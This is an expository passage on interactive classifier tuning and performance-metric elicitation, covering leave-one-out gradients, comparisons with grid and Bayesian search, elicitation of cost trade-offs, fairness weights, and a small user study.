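Two training cases are enough to check the leave-one-out formula. Suppose their labels are 1 and −1, each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and λ is 0.5. Then *G* has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the learned weights are 1 and −1, and the diagonal entries of *G*⁻¹ are 0.75. The first case's ordinary score is 0.5, which has the right sign, but its leave-one-out score is 1 − 1/0.75, or about −0.33, which has the wrong sign. Training on the second case alone gives the first case the same score, because the second case's weight is then −1/1.5, and multiplying that by their similarity of 0.5 gives about −0.33.

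The gradient needs only the same inverse. For any setting θ, let *Z* be *G*⁻¹ multiplied by the rate at which *G* changes with θ. Then

∂*f*ᵢ/∂θ = [*ZG*⁻¹*y*]ᵢ / [*G*⁻¹]ᵢᵢ − [*G*⁻¹*y*]ᵢ [*ZG*⁻¹]ᵢᵢ / ([*G*⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)².

In the example, the first case's score rises at a rate of 0.22 as λ increases. But the score is −0.5/(1 + λ), which never reaches zero, so no change in λ can correct this case. A user who clicked to correct it would get a notice that the request had failed, unless the program could also adjust another setting.

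Researchers still use closed-form leave-one-out scores to choose hyperparameters automatically, for example in *Density Ratio-Free Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues added the link from a click to the gradient.

### How many cases it can handle

The time needed to invert *G* grows with the cube of the number of cases, so twice as many cases take about eight times as long. On a 3 GHz dual-processor machine with 8 GB of memory, Kapoor and colleagues achieved interactive speed with up to 3,000 cases. In the MIT lecture slides *Regularized Least Squares*, Frogner (2011) put the practical limit for this type of classifier on a workstation of the time at about 10,000 cases, mainly because of memory. A lower limit for interactive use makes sense, because the program may need several inversions to find the right step size while the user waits.

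Kapoor and colleagues also tried Gaussian process classifiers, which work with a probability distribution over possible classifiers instead of a single one. Training with the approximation they used also produces leave-one-out estimates, but there is no obvious formula for the gradients, so the program has to estimate them numerically. This is feasible only because there are few settings. The limit for this version was 400 cases. In both versions, users can work with more data if they are willing to wait longer after each click.

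A later mathematical result could extend the approach to other models. Burn (2020), in *Optimizing Approximate Leave-one-out Cross-validation to Tune Hyperparameters*, derived efficient gradients for an approximate leave-one-out formula that covers a large class of regularised models, including logistic regression. Burn used the gradients to tune hyperparameters automatically, but tuning them from clicks requires the same kind of quantity.

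### Clicking against a grid

Kapoor and colleagues first compared clicking with an exhaustive search on three standard two-class datasets from the public UCI repository. The two settings to choose were the kernel width and λ. The grid search tried all 10,000 combinations of values from 0.05 to 5, in steps of 0.05, and kept the one with the highest leave-one-out accuracy. The researchers split each dataset at random ten times, using 60% of the cases for training and 40% for testing. The table gives average test accuracy, with standard errors in brackets, and average time.

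| Dataset | Accuracy, clicking | Accuracy, grid | Time, clicking | Time, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 92.55% (0.8) | 91.63% (0.5) | 38 s | 111 s |
| Sonar | 86.90% (1.8) | 86.31% (1.1) | 20 s | 39 s |
| Heart | 82.48% (0.9) | 82.22% (0.9) | 32 s | 54 s |

Clicking was more accurate on all three, but by about one standard error or less. Ionosphere has 351 cases according to R Documentation's *ionosphere* page, so each test set had about 140, and the largest difference in the table is little more than one case per test set. It is fair to conclude that the two methods did equally well, so the differences don't need the explanation Kapoor and colleagues suggest, which is that clicking gained by reaching values between the grid points.

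Kapoor and colleagues describe the settings the two methods chose as fairly close. This is true of the kernel widths but not of λ, which averaged 0.64 for clicking and 0.22 for the grid on Ionosphere, and 0.86 and 1.71 on Heart. If such different values give nearly the same accuracy, these problems have a wide range of good settings, and a much coarser grid might have found one.

The time saving is also less impressive than it looks. Rifkin and Lippert show that, for a fixed kernel, decomposing the similarity table once lets one test a fine range of λ values in almost no extra time. The decomposition takes perhaps four times as long as training once. The grid had only 100 kernel widths, so 100 decompositions would have covered all 10,000 combinations. Kapoor and colleagues don't report using this shortcut. If they didn't, a grid search that used it could probably have finished before the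 person did. Clicking also takes up somebody's attention, whereas a grid search can run unattended.

### Better rivals than a grid

An adaptive search, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, would have been a more demanding comparison. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used one to tune the same two settings of the same type of classifier, measuring squared error with the leave-one-out formula. Their classifiers averaged 83.3% accuracy over 100 splits of a heart dataset from the same repository. The splits were different, so this doesn't show that their search was better than clicking, but it gives no reason to think that a person was needed.

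Bayesian optimisation is a more elaborate adaptive search that models how performance depends on the settings and uses that model to pick promising ones. It has not displaced manual tuning. *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 71 machine learning practitioners and found that more had used manual tuning than any other method, followed by Bayesian optimisation and then grid search. Some of the reasons had little to do with accuracy. In the survey, 69% had tuned settings to understand their model better, and one interviewee preferred manual tuning for requirements that are hard to formalize, such as smooth model output. That is much closer to what Kapoor and colleagues designed their tool for than a search for the highest accuracy is.

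When the goal is a known score, AI agents based on language models can now do the tuning too. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five attempts at each of 30 tasks taken from research code. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over the starting settings and 1 means matching the task's reference result, the best agent averaged 0.41, compared with −0.03 for random search and −0.11 for TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation.

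The ranking changed when the methods had more attempts. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, allowed 24 hours to tune a small language model, enough for about 300 attempts. When every method chose values for the same 14 settings, TPE clearly beat the agents. An agent that could rewrite the training code almost matched TPE, and a hybrid of an agent and a classical optimizer did best. Five attempts give an adaptive search very little to learn from, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Each attempt in the 24-hour study took five minutes of training, too long for someone waiting to see the effect of a click.

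### Combining kernels

Kapoor and colleagues next used clicks to set the weights of several kernels. They began with an artificial problem in which a circle separates two classes. The starting model had equal weight on a linear kernel and a very narrow RBF kernel, and none on the polynomial kernel that could fit the circle. As the user clicked, most of the weight moved to the polynomial kernel, and the final weights were close to those that three automatic methods had found. The user saw only the confusion matrix, not the boundary between the classes.

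They next used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. In each of ten runs, they picked ten classes at random, trained on 15 images per class and tested on the rest. The user combined four kernels designed for comparing images and needed only 10.3 clicks on average. Test accuracy was 86.87%, compared with 84.53% for an automatic method based on Gaussian processes and 82.47% for another automatic method of combining kernels.

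These gaps are larger than those on the UCI datasets, but it isn't clear that the person's involvement caused them. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that clicking did better because it works directly on leave-one-out errors, while the automatic methods optimize an indirect measure of how well the kernels suit the data. If so, a program that minimized leave-one-out error might have done as well without a person, but they didn't include one in this comparison.

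They also don't report how many people did the clicking, in this experiment or on the UCI datasets, or what those people knew about machine learning. The standard errors describe how much results varied between random splits of the data, not between users. One skilled person could have produced all of the results, so they don't show how well others would do. Both experiments aimed for overall accuracy, which a program can calculate. The results therefore show that clicks can steer hyperparameters to a good model, but not whether a person can use clicks to express a preference.

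### More settings, more room to overfit

Unlike the 2010 study of ManiMatrix, these experiments measured accuracy on cases not used for tuning. Tuning by clicking was no less accurate on those cases than the automatic methods, which is some evidence that users were not overfitting badly, although they were adjusting only a handful of settings.

Tuning more hyperparameters can make a classifier less accurate on new cases. Cawley and Talbot compared an RBF kernel that has a single width with one that has a separate width for each feature. On the heart data, which has 13 features, the separate widths reduced the total squared leave-one-out error from 42.6 to 37.0, but the share of wrong answers on test cases rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The single width did significantly better on most of their 13 datasets, and the separate widths did so on only one. With more settings to adjust, the search had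 more scope to overfit the leave-one-out error.

In their experiment a program did the searching, but a person who clicks until the leave-one-out matrix looks right is also optimizing against a limited set of cases. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) warn about this in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. If users adjust regularisation or cost weights after seeing results on training or validation data, the improvement they see may not carry over to new cases, and the problem can get worse the more freedom they have to make adjustments.

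### Unequal costs

The 2012 work comes closest to a real preference in a demonstration where one class matters more than the others. Each class has its own regularisation setting, so training can penalise errors on one class more heavily than errors on another.

*Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers* (Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz, 2006) explains why someone would retrain the model for this instead of just moving its threshold. The paper studied classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line. Moving the threshold only shifts the line, whereas training with unequal costs can also turn it. The paper found that adjusting both the training costs and the threshold gives better trade-offs between false positives and false negatives than adjusting the threshold alone. Moving the threshold would be enough if the model's probabilities were well calibrated, but a model restricted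 to a straight line often can't produce such probabilities.

Bach and colleagues also found that the best costs to use in training generally differ from the user's own. Training algorithms minimize a smooth substitute for the number of errors, which is hard to minimize directly, and the substitute distorts the balance between types of error. When the user's costs are extremely unequal, the training costs should almost always be less unequal. Even someone who knew their costs exactly could therefore get a worse classifier by training with them. This is a good argument for letting people judge the resulting confusion matrix, although Bach and colleagues had an automatic method for two classes. Their algorithm computes the classifiers for a range of cost ratios in about the time it takes to train one, and the user's costs then determine which to keep.

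Searching every combination of settings soon becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. A grid of 100 values for each class's setting has 10,000 combinations for two classes and a million for three. Kapoor and colleagues demonstrated adjusting a three-class classifier by clicking instead. They did this three times, each time treating a different class as the one whose errors mattered most and raising its count of correct answers. The boundaries moved in favor of the chosen class each time.

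The paper reports no test accuracy or total cost for these three models and does not compare them with models tuned by any other method. The preferences were also assigned for the demonstration, so nobody had to work out which errors they minded most. The demonstration shows that clicks can lead to different models for different priorities, but it did not test whether people with real priorities would end up with a model that suits them.

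## How can a trade-off be inferred from choices between two classifiers?

Metric elicitation infers a person's own performance metric by asking which of two classifiers they prefer. A builder can then use that metric to set a threshold, train a new model or rank existing ones. Editing a confusion matrix, by contrast, changes the classifier first, and the misclassification costs behind the result are a poor record of what the person values. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduced metric elicitation for two-class problems. It uses comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they rate things on an absolute scale.

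The main example is a doctor who understands the consequences of a missed cancer and of a false alarm, but has never written them down as a formula. The program shows the doctor two classifiers, or just their confusion matrices, and the doctor picks one. In this literature, whoever answers is the "oracle". The oracle can also be a whole population, as when a company runs an A/B test that gives two groups of users different classifiers and takes their responses as the answer.

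### One weight, one threshold

The simplest version assumes that the person's metric is linear. Let TP be the share of all cases that are true positives, and TN the share that are true negatives. The metric is then

*a*₀·TN + (1 − *a*₀)·TP,

where *a*₀ is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The number of patients with cancer is fixed, so each missed cancer means one true positive fewer, and each false alarm means one true negative fewer. A missed cancer is therefore (1 − *a*₀)/*a*₀ times as bad as a false alarm.

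With two classes, the best decision threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Here those costs are *a*₀ and 1 − *a*₀, which add up to 1, so the best threshold is *a*₀. If the program can find the threshold a person likes best, it has also found their metric.

### Why preference has a single peak

Each classifier corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its TP and TN. Some points are unattainable because no classifier can be right about every patient when the data are ambiguous. Hiranandani and colleagues show that the attainable points form a convex set, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. This is because one can toss a weighted coin for each patient to choose between two classifiers, and the result lies on the line between their points.

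The upper edge of this set consists of the threshold classifiers. For any fixed number of "yes" answers, a classifier finds the most cancers by answering "yes" for the patients with the highest probabilities of cancer, which is what a threshold classifier does. The edge runs from "always no" to "always yes".

If two thresholds on the edge both reach a certain score, then with a linear metric every point on the straight line between them reaches it too. The edge bulges outward, so any threshold between the two has both more true positives and more true negatives than some point on that line, and must score at least as well. The score therefore can't dip between two high points, so it rises to a single peak and then falls.

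A concrete case makes this easier to see. Suppose the probabilities are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, so half of the patients have cancer. At threshold *t*, TP is (1 − *t*²)/2 and TN is *t* − *t*²/2. Putting these into the metric gives

constant − (*t* − *a*₀)²/2.

The peak is at *t* = *a*₀, and of any two thresholds the doctor prefers the one closer to *a*₀.

### The search

A single peak permits a version of binary search. Each round has three steps:

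1. The program divides the current interval into four equal parts, which gives five thresholds, and works out the confusion matrix for each.
2. The person compares each threshold's matrix with the next one, which takes four comparisons.
3. The program keeps the half of the interval around the preferred threshold. If the preferred threshold is at or next to the lower end, it keeps the lower half. If it is the middle one, it keeps the middle half, and otherwise the upper half.

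Suppose the doctor's true weight is 0.13 and the program stops once the interval is narrower than 0.05.

| Round | Thresholds shown | Preferred | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0.063, 0.125, 0.188, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 to 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.063, 0.094, 0.125, 0.156, 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.094 to 0.156 |
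| 5 | 0.094, 0.109, 0.125, 0.141, 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.109 to 0.141 |

After five rounds and up to 20 comparisons, the program returns the midpoint of the final interval, *a*₀ = 0.125. A missed cancer then counts 0.875/0.125 = 7 times as much as a false alarm. The final interval corresponds to ratios from about 6.1 to 8.1, and the doctor's true ratio is 6.7. Hiranandani and colleagues instead divide an angle that represents the two weights, which spaces the thresholds a little differently but also takes five rounds here.

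The search needs fewer than twenty comparisons. In a follow-up, *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2020) observe that three comparisons per round are enough. If the answers are consistent, two are enough. The person compares the second threshold with the third and, if they prefer the third, compares it with the fourth. The other comparisons can still help catch contradictions.

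The number of comparisons grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the width at which the search stops, so doubling the precision requires one more round. No method based on such comparisons can improve on this growth rate, because each answer has two possible values and can at best halve the remaining possibilities. Locating the weight in one of 32 equal intervals therefore takes at least five answers. A program could get close to five by asking the person to compare two thresholds on either side of the midpoint, but the thresholds would have to be so close together that the person might not be able to tell them apart.

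The search is less efficient when one type of error is much worse than the other. If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, *a*₀ is 0.01, and five rounds end with an interval from 0 to 0.031, which includes every cost ratio above 31. A builder who expects an extreme ratio needs more rounds, or a search that spaces the thresholds by cost ratio.

### When the person answers wrongly

People sometimes choose the worse classifier by mistake. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that this can happen only when the two classifiers' scores differ by less than some small amount. Mistakes then do limited harm, because a near tie in an early round usually means that the best threshold lies between the two being compared, and the program keeps it in the interval whichever answer it gets.

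Their bound on the error in the threshold is

ε + (2/*k*₀)√(*k*₁ε_Ω),

where ε_Ω is the smallest difference in score that the person can reliably see, and *k*₀ and *k*₁ describe how densely the cases are packed near the best threshold. With evenly spread probabilities, both are 1. If the doctor can't see differences below 0.001, a little over one missed cancer per 1,000 patients, the second term is 0.063. The threshold could then end up anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.19 even with unlimited rounds, and the cost ratio anywhere from about 14 to 4. Because of the square root, halving this error requires the person to see differences a quarter of the size.

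The bound does not cover a mistake on an easy question. Suppose the doctor misreads one matrix in the first round and chooses 0.5 over 0.25. The program keeps the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, which excludes the true weight, and never searches below 0.25 again. Even if every later answer is correct, the search ends at a weight of about 0.27, where a missed cancer counts less than three times as much as a false alarm.

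Repeating each question and taking the majority answer protects against random slips, but it requires many more questions. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) analyzes random answers to a different kind of pairwise question about fairness. By its formula, if a person gives their favored answer 75% of the time, 119 independent repetitions of one question are enough to identify that answer with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a person asked the same question many times will remember their last answer, so the repetitions would hardly be independent.

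Other methods pool all the answers instead of discarding half the interval after each round. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates people's attitudes to risk from their choices between lotteries and allows for errors in any choice. On generated data, the estimates were still improving after hundreds of comparisons. The logarithmic bound for binary search depends on the much stronger assumption that people answer clear questions correctly.

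### Tests on real data

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search with simulated users, programs that answer according to a preset metric. With artificial data, the search recovered the weights almost exactly. They then used two real datasets and 28 preset metrics, half of which rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones. The table gives the share of metrics that the search failed to recover within a given error, measured as the angle between the true and recovered weights.

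| Allowed error (radians) | MAGIC, 19,020 cases | Breast cancer, 569 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 57% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.08 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.11 | 0% | 7% |

With a different regularisation setting, the failure rates at 0.11 were 7% and 43%.

An error of 0.11 radians is larger than it may seem. For someone who minds both kinds of classification error equally, the recovered ratio could fall between 0.80 and 1.25. For a true ratio of 5.7, the most unequal in the test, it could fall between about 3.4 and 15. The simulated users made no mistakes, so these failures come from the data alone. With few cases, only certain confusion matrices are achievable, and the search gets stuck at the nearest one.

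*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) also reports a preliminary study of the basic two-class method with real users. The extensions that follow were tested only with simulated users, so those tests show whether the mathematics works but not whether people could answer the questions.

### Ratio metrics such as F1

Some metrics are ratios, so the value of one more true positive depends on how many errors the classifier already makes. The F-beta family is an example:

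(1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP),

where FP and FN are the shares of false positives and false negatives. Setting β to 1 gives F1, and a larger β gives more importance to recall.

Scores on these metrics also have a single peak along the upper edge, so the same search finds the best threshold and the trade-off at that point. But many different ratios share the same trade-off there. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore run a second search along the lower edge to find the classifier the person likes least. Each search leaves one coefficient undetermined, and the program tries values for it until the two results agree, without asking more questions. For F-beta, the form of the numerator is already known, so the first search is enough.

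A person would find the second search strange. The classifiers on the lower edge predict cancer for the patients least likely to have it, and a doctor would have to say which of two such classifiers is worse. A builder who only wants the best threshold can skip this search, but scoring other classifiers requires the full formula.

The recovered coefficients are also hard to interpret, because a formula may rank classifiers well even when its coefficients don't reflect what the person cares about. In one test on the MAGIC data, the numerator of the true metric weighted true positives at 0.8 and true negatives at 0.2, but the program returned 0.23 and 0.77. The two formulas still gave roughly proportional scores to the confusion matrices in the test, because the other coefficients made up for the difference.

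### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the preference contains more than one number, and Hiranandani describes two ways to find them. The simpler one gives each class its own weight and assumes that only correct answers matter. To compare the weights of rain and cloud, the program shows two classifiers that never answer "sun". Both are wrong about every sunny day, so sunny days can't affect the choice, and the problem reduces to the two-class search. With *c* classes this takes *c* − 1 searches. At 20 comparisons per search, six classes take 100 comparisons and 101 classes take 2,000.

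The other method gives each kind of mistake its own weight, for a total of *c*² − *c* weights. The set of achievable results has many dimensions and an irregular shape, but it always contains a ball centered on random guessing. For any list of weights, the best point in this ball is on its surface, in the direction of those weights. The program searches the surface by adjusting one angle at a time, with the others fixed, and cycles through all the angles several times.

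Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, calculate that finding *q* weights to precision ε takes 16(*q* − 1)log(π/2ε) comparisons. With the logarithm to base 2, because each round halves an interval, three classes (*q* = 6) at their precision of ε = 0.001 take about 850 comparisons. All of these would be between classifiers that perform close to random guessing. If the person's metric is linear, the same weights apply to good classifiers. But a person who finds all of the compared classifiers useless might not answer in the way the theory assumes.

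### Fairness between groups

The same paper extends the method to people who also care whether a classifier makes more mistakes for one group than for another. Consider cancer screening for two groups, A and B. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the classifier misses and *f* the share of healthy people it wrongly alarms. The person's total cost, which should be as low as possible, is

(1 − λ)(*a*₁*m* + *a*₂*f*) + λ(*b*₁|*m*_A − *m*_B| + *b*₂|*f*_A − *f*_B|).

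The first part is the cost of errors overall, and the second is the cost of differences between the groups. Here λ is the balance between the two parts (not the strength of regularisation). The absolute values make the formula non-linear, so the program can't search for all of the weights at once. Hiranandani and colleagues get around this by choosing questions for which the formula becomes linear:

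1. **Errors.** The program shows only classifiers that treat both groups alike. The second part is then zero, and the search finds the ratio of *a*₁ to *a*₂.
2. **Differences.** The program gives group B a classifier that always answers "cancer", so *m*_B is 0 and *f*_B is 1. The differences become *m*_A and 1 − *f*_A, with no absolute values. The cost is now linear in group A's error rates, with weights (1 − λ)*a*₁*t*₁ + λ*b*₁ and (1 − λ)*a*₂*t*₂ − λ*b*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are group A's shares of the people with and without cancer. A search finds the ratio of these weights. The program then gives group B a classifier that always answers "healthy", which reverses the signs of the terms with *b*, and finds a second ratio. Two equations are enough to solve for *b*₁ and *b*₂, up to a common factor.
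3. **Balance.** The program gives group B random guesses. For each candidate value of λ, it works out which classifier for group A would be best, and the person compares these classifiers. Preference again has a single peak, at the person's own λ.

With more groups, step 2 has to cover every pair of groups. The number of comparisons is proportional to the number of unknown weights, which is about as low as one could hope for, but there are many weights. By the paper's formulas, two classes and two groups take about 550 comparisons, and three of each take about 6,000. The largest simulated case, with five of each, takes about 68,000, which is feasible for a program but too many for a committee of ethicists. If the same weights apply to every pair of groups, far fewer comparisons are needed.

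Hiranandani and colleagues also used the recovered metrics to rank 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. These rankings matched those of the simulated users almost perfectly, while rankings from common default metrics matched less closely. Small errors in the weights may therefore matter little when choosing among existing models.

The questions in step 2 are again far from any real decision, since no hospital would consider telling everyone in one group that they have cancer. The metric depends only on each group's average error rates, and a classifier can have equal rates for both groups and still treat similar individuals differently. The method also assumes that the groups are known and don't overlap.

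### Preferences that change with the error rate

A linear metric gives the same value to raising a class's recall from 50% to 60% as to raising it from 85% to 95%. Someone who wants no class to do very badly would value the first improvement more. A metric that reflects this preference is one minus the average squared shortfall from perfect recall. It gives recalls of 100% and 60% a score of 0.92, and recalls of 80% and 80% a score of 0.96, although both pairs average 80%.

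Hiranandani and colleagues recover quadratic metrics, which have squared terms, by treating a smooth curve as almost straight over a short distance. The program runs the linear search in several small regions, finds the trade-off in each, and works out the squared terms from how the trade-off changes between regions. For *k* classes there are on the order of *k*² unknowns, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion. They prove that no method can do much better without further assumptions. With 1,000 classes there would be about a million unknowns, so they recommend letting groups of classes share weights.

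The approach has a built-in conflict. The regions must be small for the straight-line approximation to hold, but within a small region all classifiers are similar and the person makes more mistakes. In the paper's error bound, this appears as the term

√(ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ),

where ϱ is the radius of a region. Shrinking the region reduces the first part and increases the second. The best radius is √ε_Ω, and if a person can't see differences below 0.0001, the term is still about 0.14. Simulated users who never err don't have this problem, so the good results in the paper's experiments say little about how the method would cope with people.

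### Money and waiting time

A confusion matrix doesn't show what a classifier costs to run or how long it takes to answer. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds such properties to the metric as extra terms, each with its own weight. Its new idea is to treat money or delay like another class. The program shows the person classifiers that trade accuracy on the first class against money or delay, and a binary search finds how much of that accuracy the person would give up to save money or time.

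In a test with two classes and two extra properties, the program needed 120 comparisons, and with three of each it needed 200. Each search takes ten rounds of four comparisons to narrow an interval from a width of 1 to below 0.001, and the two tests involved three and five searches respectively. The recovered weights matched the true ones to two decimal places.

The data were favorable, however, because Bhateja and colleagues generated ten million artificial cases and assumed that accuracy and each extra property trade off along a known, smooth curve. That curve is a Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another. A hospital choosing between four commercial products has four points instead of a curve. The program could add imaginary products to the comparisons, but people would then be comparing numbers that don't belong to any real classifier.

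### Answers that name several classes

Some classifiers can return a set of classes when the prediction is uncertain, for example "shirt or coat". A larger set is more likely to contain the right class but less informative. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, try to find out how much imprecision a person will accept.

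A correct single answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. A correct set of two classes is worth (θ + 1)/4, where θ is the person's tolerance, between 1 and 3. When θ is 1, a correct pair is worth half as much as a correct single answer, and when θ is 3, it is worth the same.

The program finds θ by comparing a precise classifier with a cautious one. Suppose the precise one is right 80% of the time. The cautious one gives a correct single answer 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time. They are equally good when

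0.80 = 0.65 + 0.20(θ + 1)/4,

which gives θ = 2. A person who prefers the cautious classifier must have a tolerance above 2, and the range from 1 to 3 has been cut in half with one comparison.

Lopes de Souza and colleagues doubt that people who aren't experts in classification can compare tables of percentages, so their program shows them real cases, such as photographs of clothes, with each classifier's answer. It adds cases one at a time until the two classifiers would be equally good for someone whose tolerance is in the middle of the remaining range. Across six datasets, a comparison needed 4 to 12 cases, and the search converged on the simulated user's tolerance of 1.4 every time. The paper describes experiments with real users as the obvious next step.

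Concrete cases are easier to understand, but a person may judge the particular cases rather than the general pattern. With eight photographs, one embarrassing mistake could determine the person's choice. The formula also accounts only for the size of a set. As Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out, if the right answer is "car", a user may prefer a set of three vehicles to a set containing a car and an animal, even though the second set is smaller.

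### Testing the assumptions

All versions based on confusion matrices assume that two classifiers with the same matrix are equally good. A doctor may disagree if one misses slow-growing tumors and the other misses aggressive ones. The same problem arises with Elkan's credit card payments, where the cost of an error depends on the amount. Adding classes, such as one for each type of tumor, would help but would also mean asking more questions. Hiranandani and colleagues explicitly leave out preferences about how complex or understandable a model is.

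The basic method also assumes that the metric is linear. If a clinic can do 50 follow-up scans a week, the first 50 false alarms might be a nuisance, but the 51st might delay treatment for someone who is ill. The search would still return a single weight, and the result would not show that the metric wasn't linear. A simple check would be to ask a few extra questions at the end and see whether the recovered metric predicts the answers.

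The metric must also stay fixed while the person answers. Someone who has just seen how many cancers a high threshold misses may start to give missed cancers more weight, but the search can't return to an interval it has discarded. ManiMatrix allows for such changes better, because its users can undo their clicks and change direction.

Hiranandani and colleagues say an advantage of the fairness and quadratic versions is that a metric can be reused on other data, provided the expert believes that the trade-offs are the same. That condition is easy to break by accident, because these versions use error rates within each class, while the basic version uses shares of all cases. If half of the patients have cancer, giving equal weight to the two error rates makes a missed cancer as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% have cancer, the same weights make a missed cancer 99 times as bad. When the share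 of patients with cancer changes, a person can keep either the weights on the error rates or the relative harm of the two errors, but not both, so they have to know which one they meant.

The proof for the basic method requires the classifier's probabilities to have a smooth distribution, with no gaps and no large group of cases at the same value. Many classifiers don't meet this condition. A small decision tree might give every patient a probability of 0.05, 0.3 or 0.9. Every threshold above 0.05 and up to 0.3 then produces the same matrix, so the program can't distinguish a cost ratio of 3 from one of 18. This doesn't affect how that tree should classify patients, but it matters if the builder wants to use the metric for another model. Poor calibration also distorts the cost ratio, as it did for the 99.9% threshold of Sahami and colleagues' spam filter.

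The hardest assumption to satisfy may be that people can tell similar confusion matrices apart. In the last round of the worked example, the doctor has to choose between thresholds of 0.125 and 0.141. Per 1,000 patients, the first gives about 383 false alarms and 8 missed cancers, and the second about 369 and 10. By the doctor's metric, the difference is equivalent to one missed cancer in about 20,000 patients. Probably no one could judge this reliably. Each time the search halves the interval, the difference in score between neighboring thresholds shrinks to roughly a quarter, so the questions quickly become harder.

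A wrong answer at this stage does little harm to the classifier, because the two thresholds are almost equally good. The cost ratio is less certain. After three rounds, the ratio in the example could still be anywhere from about 4 to 15, and the last two rounds narrow it to between 6 and 8 only if the doctor can see the small differences between the thresholds. A program could report the wider range, or stop when the person says they can't choose.

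## Do elicited preferences match what people want?

Metric elicitation assumes that people can compare two confusion matrices and that their choices reflect a fixed weight. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) were the first to test this on people. Their preliminary study, reported in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* and also by Hiranandani, had ten participants. Later extensions of the method by Bhateja and colleagues and Lopes de Souza and colleagues returned to simulated users, so most of the direct evidence still comes from those ten people.

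### Ten people choose between cancer tests

The participants were 25 to 28 years old, and all had a postgraduate degree or were studying for one. Five had no knowledge of machine learning, and none said they worked in healthcare, so they stood in for the doctor in the method's usual example.

Ali and colleagues trained a classifier on half of 699 breast tumor samples and computed its confusion matrix at each decision threshold on the other half. Participants saw two "computer systems" side by side and chose the one they preferred. For each system, a flow chart and a bar chart showed how many of 100 patients it labeled high or low risk, and how many in each group had cancer. A binary search chose the pairs until it had narrowed the threshold to an interval of less than 0.05, which took at most 15 questions. The program then showed 15 random pairs without announcing the change, and the researchers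 counted how often the recovered metric predicted the participant's choice.

The recovered weights on true positives ranged from 0.641 to 0.969, so a missed cancer counted between 1.8 and 31 times as much as a false alarm. The metrics predicted 136 of the 150 later choices (91%), ranging from 73% to 100% for individuals.

In interviews afterwards, all ten said that missing a cancer was the worse mistake, but nobody could say with confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier than stating a number. Ali and colleagues take this as support for the method, since it gets a number from people who can't give one. But the search returns a number whatever the answers are, so the result doesn't show that the person had that number in mind.

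The display may also have affected the weights. It rounded results to whole patients out of 100, and Hiranandani notes that this made some pairs look identical and others seem to differ only in false alarms. When only false alarms differed, anyone would choose the option with fewer, however much they minded missed cancers, and the search would move toward a higher threshold. Six of the ten participants ended at 0.859 or 0.875, which are neighboring results in this search. They may have shared a preference, or the rounding may have caused the similar results. Hiranandani suggests showing results out of 10,000 or more.

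### How good is 91%?

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline, so it isn't clear how good 91% is. A much simpler rule might have predicted the choices just as well. The way they made the test pairs allows a rough estimate of how well such a rule would do.

According to Hiranandani, the test matrices came from a circle of radius 0.1 around the point where true positives are 0.175 of all cases and true negatives are 0.325. About 35% of the samples were malignant, so a classifier at this point labels about half of each class correctly, as a coin toss would. No classifier inside the circle is more than about 64% accurate, but the search used the best matrices the classifier could achieve. The test therefore checked whether a preference between good classifiers also predicts choices between bad ones, which a doctor would rarely have to make.

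The circle does make the mathematics easy. If the program picks the two classifiers independently and evenly around the center, the direction from one to the other is equally likely to be any direction. Now draw each metric as an arrow whose coordinates are its two weights. A metric prefers the classifier that lies further along its arrow. Two metrics disagree only when the direction between the classifiers falls in one of two wedges, and each wedge is as wide as the angle θ between the arrows. The share of disagreements is therefore

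2θ / 360° = θ / 180°.

Plain accuracy weights true positives and true negatives equally, so its arrow is at 45° to the true-positive axis. The arrow for 0.141 TN + 0.859 TP, the metric of three participants, is at 9.3°. The angle between them is 35.7°, so the two metrics rank 20% of pairs in opposite order.

A stronger baseline is the rule "always choose the system that misses fewer cancers", which most participants said they had mainly followed. Its arrow lies along the true-positive axis, 9.3° from the same metric's arrow, so the rule and the metric agree on 95% of pairs. The last two columns of the table give these calculated figures for every metric in the study.

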